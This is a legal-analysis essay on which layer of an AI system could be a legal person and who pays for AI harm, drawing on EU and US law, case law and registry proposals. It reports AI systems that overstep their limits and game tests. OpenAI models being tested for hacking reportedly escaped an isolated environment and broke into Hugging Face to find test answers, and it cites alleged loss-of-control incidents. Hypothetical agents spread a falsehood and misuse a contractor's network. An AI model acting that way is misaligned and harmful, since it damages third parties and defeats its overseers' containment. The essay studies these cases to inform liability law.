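# Which part of an AI system should be the legal person, and who pays when it does harm

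## The layers of an AI system and what a legal person is

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties in its own name under some legal system. Human beings are legal persons from birth. Companies and states are also legal persons, as are temples and rivers in a few countries. AI systems are not legal persons. The Law Commission of England and Wales takes this as given in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), so for now every legal question about an AI system is about the people and companies that make, sell or rely on it.

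Scholars have argued about changing this since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article that later writers treat as the classic on the subject. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. A group of experts replied in an open letter that the idea was ethically and legally inappropriate, and nothing came of it.

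The Parliament was thinking of robots, which are easy to point at. The AI systems that now write software, answer customers and place orders have no body. They consist of layers, which different companies may control and which last for very different lengths of time. Anyone who proposes to make an AI liable, or to give it a right, has to say which part or grouping (the "unit") would bear the liability or hold the right. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with Anthropic's AI, Claude. They ask which Claude Anthropic is training when it trains Claude to behave well. It could be the base model, each customised version, or each conversation.

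### From the weights to the swarm

The model is a file of weights, many billions of numbers that a developer has tuned by training on text and other data. It does nothing until somebody loads it onto computer chips and gives it input. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run thousands of copies at once. The model lasts as long as someone stores it, which may be long after the developer has stopped selling it; Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers decides who may run them. With an open model such as the Chinese Qwen, whoever downloads the file controls that copy, and the developer cannot recall it. A model owns nothing and is itself property, often a closely guarded trade secret.

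A deployment is the model as one company offers it, with that company's instructions, tools and settings. Many firms may stand between the model file and the user. The Law Commission gives the example of a diagnostic system for a healthcare provider: one company supplies a general-purpose model, a second adapts it for diagnosis, a specialist firm prepares the extra data, a software developer writes the program around it, and the provider's staff use the results on patients. All of them shape the deployment, and none controls it alone. The deployment lasts as long as the company offers it, though the company can change the instructions or the underlying model overnight. Any money the deployment earns belongs to the company.

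An instance is one running copy of the model, together with the text of its conversation or task. It starts when a user opens the conversation or sets the task, and it can last for seconds or through a long project. It has no fixed physical location, since a single conversation can move between chips in several data centres. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing we talk to is roughly this, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that neither the abstract model nor the hardware is a good candidate. On one account that *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses, a change of model ends the virtual instance even though the conversation continues on the screen, so the user may not notice. Whoever set the task controls the instance, within limits that the developer and the deploying company have built in. An operator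 can copy an instance halfway through, so that two successors have an equal claim to be the original. An instance may spend money, but only from an account in somebody else's name.

Most instances that do lasting work run inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores notes between calls, and supplies tools and credentials such as passwords and payment keys. A scaffold and one or more models together make up an agent entity, which can last for years while its parts change. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship that has had every plank replaced, because an agent can receive new weights, instructions and memories with no obvious moment when the first agent ends and a second begins. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, directs its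 proposals at this layer rather than at the underlying models, because people can build a relationship with something that remembers them. The paper's hard case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. Such an agent has practical control of its money because it holds the keys, but it does not own the money.

Finally, there is the swarm, in which many instances, possibly of different models, work on one task. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 subagents at a time. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented household whose Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and works alongside a cluster of cheap Qwen agents that test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using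 a defence contractor's network. The Qwen instances no longer exist, and no company acknowledges the instance that approved the routing as its own. A swarm may last twenty minutes. Often one instance assigns work to the others, but the people behind the various parts may never have heard of each other, and the swarm has no shared funds.

An AI can also be divided in other ways. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems form identities, finds many coherent boundaries, including the persona. *This Is So Claude!* reports a list of six, among them the lineage of successive models and the character that users recognise across them. These divisions are less promising for a court, since a character has no file, account or address of its own, though they may matter a good deal to philosophers of mind.

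The layers also combine in everything an AI agent does. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of reward during training, the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. A bad decision may therefore have causes in several layers, and picking a unit to answer for it is partly a matter of choice.

### A status that comes in parts

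Legislatures and courts can grant or refuse legal personality. In 2022 Idaho barred anyone from granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The bill's sponsor had warned her colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, along with land, weather and plants. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such bills, reports that legislators have introduced them in twelve states and passed them in Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee. These laws settle the question of AI personhood in those four states, whatever anyone discovers about machine minds, until a later legislature repeals them. The Regulatory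 Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently.

A legislature could also grant legal personhood to something without first finding that it has a mind. Companies are legal persons but have no feelings, and newborn babies are full legal persons but cannot sign a contract. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates three concepts that people tend to blur when they use the word "agency". Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. Legal agency is the further ability to create them by one's own acts, which an adult has and a baby lacks. Moral agency concerns intentions and inner motives, and neither legal personhood nor legal agency presupposes it.

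Scholars disagree more about what the status contains. On the common definition, anything that has one right or duty, or even just the capacity to have one, is a legal person. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), Visa Kurki thinks this definition requires too little and proposes a "bundle theory" instead. On this theory, legal personhood, like ownership, consists of many separate incidents. No single incident is essential, but the typical legal person has most of them. Kurki sorts the incidents into two groups.

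The passive incidents require no ability to act, so a baby can have them all. They include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, protection from being owned, and the capacity to own property and to benefit from a contract. They also include standing in court, recognition as the victim of a crime, and legal recognition of harm, so that a wrongdoer owes compensation. The active incidents require some ability to act. They are the power to manage one's own affairs without a representative, for example by making contracts, and responsibility under criminal law and the law of civil wrongs.

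Whether Virginia's delivery robots are legal persons depends on the choice of theory. State law gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Some scholars conclude that the legislature has granted robots rights and duties, which would make them legal persons on the common definition. Kurki reads the phrase as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules, and points out that a driver who crushed one would presumably compensate its owner. Kurki admits that the bundle theory leaves the boundary between persons and everything else unclear. But it suits AI well, because a legislature could let an agent entity own property and answer lawsuits without giving it a right to life. Leibo and colleagues go further and propose a different bundle for each kind of AI.

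David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that a legislature can make anything a legal person by official decision alone. Kurki offers a counterexample, a sip of coffee taken at 5.35 one afternoon in June 2022. A law that made the sip a legal person would be hard even to understand. Some limits therefore exist, and in Kurki's view they concern whether a thing can have interests or act. The example matters for the layers of an AI system because an instance that ran for four seconds last spring is more like the sip than a company is.

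### Who acted, who pays, who holds rights

Arguments about AI personality often treat these three questions as one, although existing law regularly answers them differently. In an earlier book chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki describes the software that investment banks use to trade shares. It makes most of its trades with no human involved, so in the everyday sense the software acted. Yet each trade is the bank's contract, and the bank pays and owns the shares. Enslaved people in the American South were in almost the reverse position, because courts could convict them of crimes while the law denied them most of the rights of a person. And if a legislature banned cruelty to household robots that could feel pain, those robots would gain a protection without taking on any duties.

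For AI, Kurki suggests asking how far the system's property and debts are separate from its owner's, how far it can make binding decisions that nobody else can cancel, and how often it bears the final responsibility for harm. The answers can differ. A teenager's savings are legally separate from her father's, so his creditors cannot take them, but he may still have a say in how she spends them. Similarly, an AI could have its own fund and still need a human's approval for every contract. It could also have wide freedom to contract but no fund, in which case the owner should pay for any harm it does.

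Consciousness matters less for making contracts than for holding rights purely for one's own sake, as a baby does. Kurki would reserve such rights for beings of "ultimate value", and whether any AI is such a being is a moral question that registering it as a company would not settle. To make a contract with an AI, Kurki argues, a business partner only needs to be able to rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to the terms, whether or not it consciously understands them.

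### Five tasks for a bearer of liability

If a legislature wanted to hold some unit of an AI system responsible for harm, the unit it chose would have to be able to do five things.

1. Identification. Outsiders must be able to tell the unit from others like it and find the same one again when the case comes to court. People have names, birth dates and national insurance numbers, and the Law Commission expects that AI persons would need some equivalent. Leibo and colleagues speak of "addressability", by which they mean that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

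2. Attribution. Some rule has to connect a particular act to the unit. For companies, the law does this by counting what employees do within their authority as the company's own act. An AI unit would need a comparable rule, and records good enough to apply it.

3. Assets. A unit that is to pay compensation must be able to own something, and must in fact own enough. The Law Commission counts the complexity of arranging this among the reasons against AI personality, next to the danger that developers would use the AI as a shield against their own liability.

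4. Representation. Somebody has to receive the court papers, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle. A baby's representative does this in the baby's name, so the unit need not manage it alone, but the law must say who does.

5. Response to sanctions. A penalty should change what the unit does next. Besides fines, Kurki mentions compulsory work, reprogramming and destruction. None of them deters if the unit has already ceased to exist, or if the part that loses out is not the part that makes the decisions.

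A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it had a registration number and a lawyer but no money, its victims could win a judgment but collect nothing. A well-stocked fund that paid out regardless of what the AI did would compensate victims but wouldn't change the AI's behavior.

### The supplier and the 200 purchasing agents

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice of which part of an AI system to treat as a legal person. A developer trains a model and sells access to it. A wholesaler builds a purchasing agent on that model, with its own instructions, a record of past orders and a company mailbox, and runs 200 copies at once. One copy falsely tells several other buyers that a supplier is insolvent. The buyers cancel their orders, and the supplier loses 400,000 euros.

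Today the supplier could sue only people and companies, most obviously the wholesaler, which is the principal (the party on whose behalf the agent acts). If the law also allowed a claim against the AI itself, the supplier's lawyer would have to decide what to name as the defendant.

The defendant could be the model. But the same weights serve thousands of other customers, and it is unclear whether a judgment would bind all of those uses or what the model would pay with. It could be the deployment, the purchasing agent as the wholesaler configured it, which makes sense if a careless instruction caused the error, but suing it may be no different from suing the wholesaler. It could be the instance that sent the messages, which most literally acted, since the other 199 sent nothing, but that instance may have shut down the same afternoon. If the defendant is the agent entity, with its memory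 and credentials, someone has to decide whether the wholesaler has one such entity or 200, and whether it is still the same one after the wholesaler changes to another developer's model before the trial. Or the lawyer could name the swarm. Perhaps the copy that wrote to the buyers found the story in a note by a second copy, which relied on a third copy's misreading of a payment date. It would then be unclear whether the defendant is one copy, three, or all 200.

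## How the law allots liability for AI today

No court today would let the supplier sue any of these, so the supplier has to sue a person or company, much as the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) draw this comparison in *Operational Agency* for American law, under which neither an animal nor a machine can be a party to a lawsuit. The only apparent exception worldwide is Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia declared a citizen in 2017. Chesterman (2026) dismisses the declaration as a publicity stunt in *From Slaves to Synths?*.

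The layers still matter because lawmakers have begun to give different duties to the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it, and the company that uses the product.

### Different duties for different layers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. Both make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care. The old law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one counts software as a product, even if customers only reach it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

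Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer cannot avoid liability simply by showing that it did not expect what its AI did. Manufacturers may have a defence, however, if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, reports that Germany is keeping this defence and Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer whose model causes harm in a way no test had revealed may therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

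Several companies can be liable for one product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A model inside a larger product is a component. If the adapted diagnostic system from the Law Commission's example injured a patient because of a flaw in the general-purpose model, the patient could claim from both the firm that sold the system and the model's developer. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others.

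Liability also depends on how long the manufacturer controls the product, which is for as long as it can send updates. This covers a model on the developer's own servers but not one that a customer has downloaded. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product for sale, the company is liable for the software's defects and the original author is not.

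A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as another that has already proved defective. Instances of an AI model are more alike than any two cars from a factory, so if a court accepted that they form a series, one successful claim might help everyone the same model has harmed. Judges can also help claimants by ordering companies to disclose documents, and by presuming a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

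The directive protects only human beings, and only against death, injury to body or mind, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that the victim uses only for work and data that the victim uses even partly for work. Someone who has lost only money, or suffered discrimination or a breach of privacy, has to rely on other laws.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought this date forward by one day. Each member state has to pass its own law to give the directive effect. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress. Delays leave victims worse off, because under general EU law a directive cannot by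 itself impose obligations on a private company.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates the layers more explicitly. It distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give the companies that build on them the information they need. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The "provider" who builds a system and the "deployer" who uses it have other duties, mainly when the system serves high-risk purposes such as hiring. A company that customises somebody else's model can also become a model provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for this at a third of the computing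 power used in the original training, which very few customers will approach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only the model. It applies to developers that train a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report before releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation.

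Both laws aim to prevent harm, but neither gives victims a claim for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Outside product liability, most victims therefore depend on ordinary contract and negligence law, which was not designed for AI.

### Companies that blamed the software

The best-known case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling. Another page of the website gave the correct policy, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal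 entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada seems to have put little work into the argument, but later rulings elsewhere have also gone against companies.

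In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her son, who had talked to the company's chatbot for months. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product, and she also let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component. The EU's directive makes the same division between model and product. The parties settled in January 2026, before any final judgment. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had made about a campaign group's funding, and treated the statement as the company's own.

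A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves an AI agent more like those in the supplier's case. Perplexity's browser agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon suspended the order. The companies disagreed over whether the customer's permission was enough or Perplexity also needed Amazon's, and neither proposed holding the agent itself responsible.

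A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was to blame.

Not every AI mistake reaches a court. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written those answers, and journalists were unsure whom to hold responsible. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the city would be the obvious party to hold liable, though suing a government over bad advice is often harder than suing an airline.

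### From "electronic persons" to laws against them

The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons in 2017 as the last item on a list that also included compulsory insurance for robots and a compensation fund. It wanted the Commission to study the new status only as a long-term option.

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on liability advised against giving AI legal personality. The group saw no need, since the law could attribute the harm to existing people and organisations. It also thought the idea would work badly, because an electronic person could pay only if someone gave it money, and that sum would in effect cap liability. Victims who had lost more would then try to get past the electronic person to the company behind it, as creditors already try to do with companies and their owners. The European Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI in a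 resolution in October 2020.

American state legislatures have gone further and written the refusal into law. Idaho and Utah ban AI personhood outright, and since April 2026 Tennessee's code has excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person". *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026) and *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) both add North Dakota and count four bans, but three is more accurate. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* explains that North Dakota's bill began as a prohibition that covered even corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead, so the question is less settled there than in the other three states.

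More bills may follow. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. A Missouri bill passed the state Senate but died in a House committee in May, after the chamber of commerce and others objected that it would stifle innovation. Its sponsor plans to try again in January. Ohio's bill was still pending in August, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, considers AI legislation in general unlikely to pass there before the December deadline. The newer bills are more detailed than Idaho's single sentence. Those in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin list things an AI may not do, such as marry, own property or bear responsibility for a harm.

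The statutes change little for now, because AI had no legal status to lose. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly constrain the courts, since American judges can develop the law themselves and might otherwise have recognised an AI as a person one day. Davis, writing for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, reports that the group sued in January 2025 to have Utah's statute declared unconstitutional, arguing that legislators were dictating legal conclusions to judges.

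Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) preserves the status of companies that the state already recognised, but neither it nor the other statutes deal with whether software may run a company. Delaware's secretary of state would like to create a type of company for software to run.

### The case for holding only people and companies liable

The most influential argument is in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), where the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people would use artificial persons to escape their own debts. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts held that its creditors could not collect from the member states because the Council was a separate legal person. An AI person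 would be easier to create than an international organisation, and a company could make one for every risky job.

If a self-driving car were a legal person, Chesterman argues, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which owns nothing. He also rejects the usual reply that companies are artificial persons too, because a company is a group of human beings to whom its decisions can be traced, whereas an AI may be opaque even to its makers. Courts can hold a company's owners personally liable in cases of fraud, but rarely do, and Chesterman expects it to be even harder to hold engineers liable when they build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it.

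An AI also does not need to be a legal person to do business. Investment banks already use trading software, and American law recognises the contracts it makes. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, whose user is bound by what it writes, including mistakes. He concludes that most legal systems could make an AI a person, but that none has to and none should for now. He would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems strictly and set money aside for harm.

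The comparison with a pen is too simple for an agent that chooses its own methods. Mukherjee and Chang, who also oppose personhood, describe a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user never asked for copying, and the developer can point to the many lawful uses of its product, so the AI's autonomy shields every human involved from liability.

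The proposed remedy is to use the AI's behaviour as evidence about the people involved. The goals it pursued would serve as evidence of their intent, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care they took. A court would then draw a graph of who influenced what, and divide the blame among developer, customiser, deployer and user. This could help a judge who has good records, but it would be expensive for a small claim.

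Strict liability is simpler than fault liability because it requires no proof of fault. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that it is a "mere tool". They argue that a natural or legal person must ultimately be liable. In their view, the law should apply ordinary fault liability, impose strict liability or prohibit the use, depending on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised the AI is.

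A Harvard group bases a similar scheme on medieval English law, which distinguished safe dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves. The group sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. In Farrar's account, the city chatbot counts as a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients counts as a pit bull, and in both cases the owner pays. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered counts as a fox, which the law mostly tolerates, while a dangerous system without an owner counts as a wolf.

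Among AI systems that still have an identifiable owner, hacked ones are the hardest cases for human liability. *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article by Adrian McCullagh, who points out that "AI agent" is a technical label. In law an agent must be able to consent to the role, and software cannot. Developers and deployers therefore answer for their own conduct. If a criminal hijacks their AI, they are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. People harmed by a well-protected system that is hacked anyway may get nothing. McCullagh suggests strict liability by statute or compulsory insurance, neither of which requires making the AI a legal person.

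Together, these arguments are strong when a solvent company can be held liable for the AI. A legislature can make that company pay even if nobody was careless. Critics such as Salib and Goldstein reply that some AIs will have no such company to hold liable, and that fining a company does not deter the AI itself. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, says that today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

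### The supplier's claim under present law

The supplier that lost 400,000 euros can't recover anything under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a business and its loss is purely financial. The AI Act and SB 53 don't help it either, so it has to use national law.

A claim over the model would be against the developer. The supplier has no contract with the developer, and many countries, including Germany, rarely let one business sue another for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The wholesaler does have a contract with the developer and might recover something if the model was faulty, subject to any limits in the developer's terms.

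The supplier's best hope is a claim against the wholesaler, which deployed the agent. By the reasoning in *Moffatt*, messages from the wholesaler's mailbox are the wholesaler's messages. German law makes a business liable for spreading a false fact that endangers another's credit if it should have known the fact was false, though there is a defence for warnings that serve a legitimate interest. No employee knew about the message, so the dispute would probably be about supervision, specifically how the wholesaler had tested the agent and whether it let the agent write about other companies' finances without anyone checking.

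The instance that sent the message is useful only as evidence. If the wholesaler kept the instance's logs, the supplier can show where the story came from even though the instance has shut down. The agent entity, with its order history and credentials, belongs to the wholesaler, so replacing its model before the trial would not affect the claim.

The supplier also doesn't have to work out which of the three copies in the swarm made the mistake, since the wholesaler runs all 200. But if another company ran the copy that misread the payment date, the two companies would blame each other, and the supplier might have to sue both. If a hacker had planted the false date, the supplier could recover only by showing that one of the companies had failed to secure its system.

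## Tracing an act to a person, and deterring the AI itself

The supplier can sue the wholesaler only because it knows whose agent sent the false messages. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a reliable link from an AI's act to a responsible human or company. They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", which means dividing AIs into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty can reach the AI that misbehaved and change what it does.

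For thin identity, it matters little which part of the AI system the law picks out, as long as the label leads to the right person. All 200 purchasing agents lead to the wholesaler, so a court need not decide whether they are one agent or 200. The model's name is not enough, because it leads to the developer rather than the customer who gave the instructions. For thick identity, the choice of part matters a great deal, because a penalty may deter nobody if the law's boundaries between AIs do not match the boundaries between their goals.

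Even thin identity is hard to secure, because anyone who might be liable for an AI would prefer its acts to be hard to trace. Starting a new AI instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company. Arbel and colleagues compare the solution to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Regulators would need something similar to license AI agents for medicine or finance, because otherwise they could not tell whose agents lacked a licence.

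### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that autonomous agents carried out from start to finish. The company stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It used AI tools to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the log did not show whose agents they were. Hugging Face also did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an open one.

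Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, and Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

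Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible because OpenAI had records and came forward. If a private individual had run an open model on rented computers, Hugging Face might never have found out. But once OpenAI was identified, nobody had to work out how many AIs had taken part or which was to blame. California's attorney general alleges that there were about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but the lawsuit he filed on 16 November has only two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He accuses them of endangering and misleading the public. He wants the court to make them change their practices, surrender any profits from those practices, and each pay 2,500 dollars for every violation of the state's unfair competition law.

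### Identifiers and registries

Several tools could make thin identity less dependent on a company's honesty. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, so that anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it and an investigator would know whom to contact. Related tools have followed, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent an identity in a company's computer systems and requires a human sponsor. Singapore is studying whether to track agents through an adapted version of the web's domain name system and whether it needs a national registry.

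Blycha and colleagues object that existing technical tools can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which begins with a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. The registrar keeps the names out of the public record, but a business can still check within moments that someone is responsible for an agent.

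Each registered agent carries a signed credential that sets out what it may do. Separate software checks every significant act against the owner's rules before it happens, and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a human. If the agent creates a helper, the helper gets its own registry entry under the agent's and can never have more authority than the agent. The agent's authority lapses at limits the owner set in advance, even if the agent has lost contact with the registry. The owner can also revoke that authority at any time, which ends the authority of all the helpers too. Businesses in the scheme refuse to deal with agents that have no registered owner.

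This would help the supplier. Even if the copy that wrote to the buyers had run for only thirty seconds, its entry would lead to the wholesaler, and a record of the act would survive. A rule against writing about other companies' finances might have prevented the message.

It would have done much less for Hugging Face, because a business can turn away an unregistered agent that asks for access, but OpenAI's models broke in. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for copies of open models that run on hardware outside the scheme, since participating businesses can refuse to deal with those copies but cannot stop them from running. They have not yet tested whether the architecture controls self-copying agents, or at what cost. They also have a commercial interest in it, as they invite governments and companies to contact them about implementing it.

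### The argument for penalising the AI

All these tools rely on humans to make the AI behave. Arbel and colleagues argue in three steps that this will often fail.

The first step is that holding principals liable is not always enough. A principal may be dead, abroad or too poor to pay. Even a careful and solvent one cannot predict every decision an agent will make, and checking each of them would cost more than the agent saves. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It may be right to hold Wal-Mart liable for poor supervision, but a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable would be perverse, because the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to kill.

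The second step is that AI agents respond to incentives. If one way of doing a task is slow or expensive, a capable agent looks for another. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online that lets readers change the legal incentives and see how language models react.

They conclude from these two premises that the law should be able to penalise the agent itself, alongside or instead of its principal. A competent agent will refrain from misconduct if the penalty would set back its goals more than the misconduct would advance them.

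One objection is that this treats software as human. Penalties work on people because people have desires, fear punishment and feel pain, and an AI may do none of these things. Arbel and colleagues reply that they make no claim about what an AI feels. They use "goal" to mean only that a system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular result. They note that even E. coli bacteria change direction to move towards nutrients and away from toxins.

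The reply shows that deterrence does not require consciousness, but not that AI agents respond to legal penalties. A bacterium reacts to a toxin in the water around it, whereas a court usually imposes a fine months or years after the act. Experiments would have to test whether an AI agent takes account of such a delayed penalty.

The premise about principals is also weaker for AI developers than the Wal-Mart comparison suggests. Wal-Mart cannot retrain an employee's motives or put him through thousands of trial runs before his first day, whereas a developer can do both with a model, though imperfectly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during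 testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since. Its spokesperson also told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, which, if so, gives a lab more reason to expect it.

Blycha and colleagues add that liability usually depends on whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. A developer that cannot predict which company its agents will attack may still be careless if it fails to contain them. The premise is much stronger for a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection and cannot supervise what follows.

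### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues argue that if the law penalises AIs, it must draw the right boundaries between them. They illustrate this with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong.

In the first version, Betty does not care about Anna at all. Suppose Betty can gain 10,000 euros by fraud and the fine is 30,000. Anna pays the fine and Betty keeps the 10,000, so Betty has every reason to do it again, even if the fine is raised to a million. If the court could tell the twins apart and fine Betty, she would lose 20,000 overall and would stop. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents.

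In the second version, neither twin minds which of them gets what she wants, as long as one does. Suppose they want one of them to open a bakery, and Betty commits fraud to pay for it. If the court fines Anna, Betty opens the bakery. Fining Betty does not help either if she has already passed the money to Anna, who can open it instead. The twins will also try to confuse the court. Anna may confess to what Betty did, or give Betty her own savings before anyone can seize them. The court has to penalise both twins, because for deterrence they are one agent.

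Arbel and colleagues mention in a footnote that a Brazilian court once faced a milder form of this problem. A DNA test could not establish which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither would admit to it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Penalising both Anna and Betty would deter Betty in either version of their story, but when the twins have separate goals, Anna is punished for something she could not prevent. With AI, drawing the unit too widely could do a great deal of damage, since a penalty on every instance of a model would disrupt thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the harm.

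The 200 purchasing agents could fit either version. If they all work to keep the wholesaler stocked, shutting down the copy that lied achieves little, because the other 199 carry on with the same goal. If each copy pursues only its own orders, penalizing one will not influence the others. Having the same weights does not determine which version applies. Arbel and colleagues describe two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and admit it is hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete.

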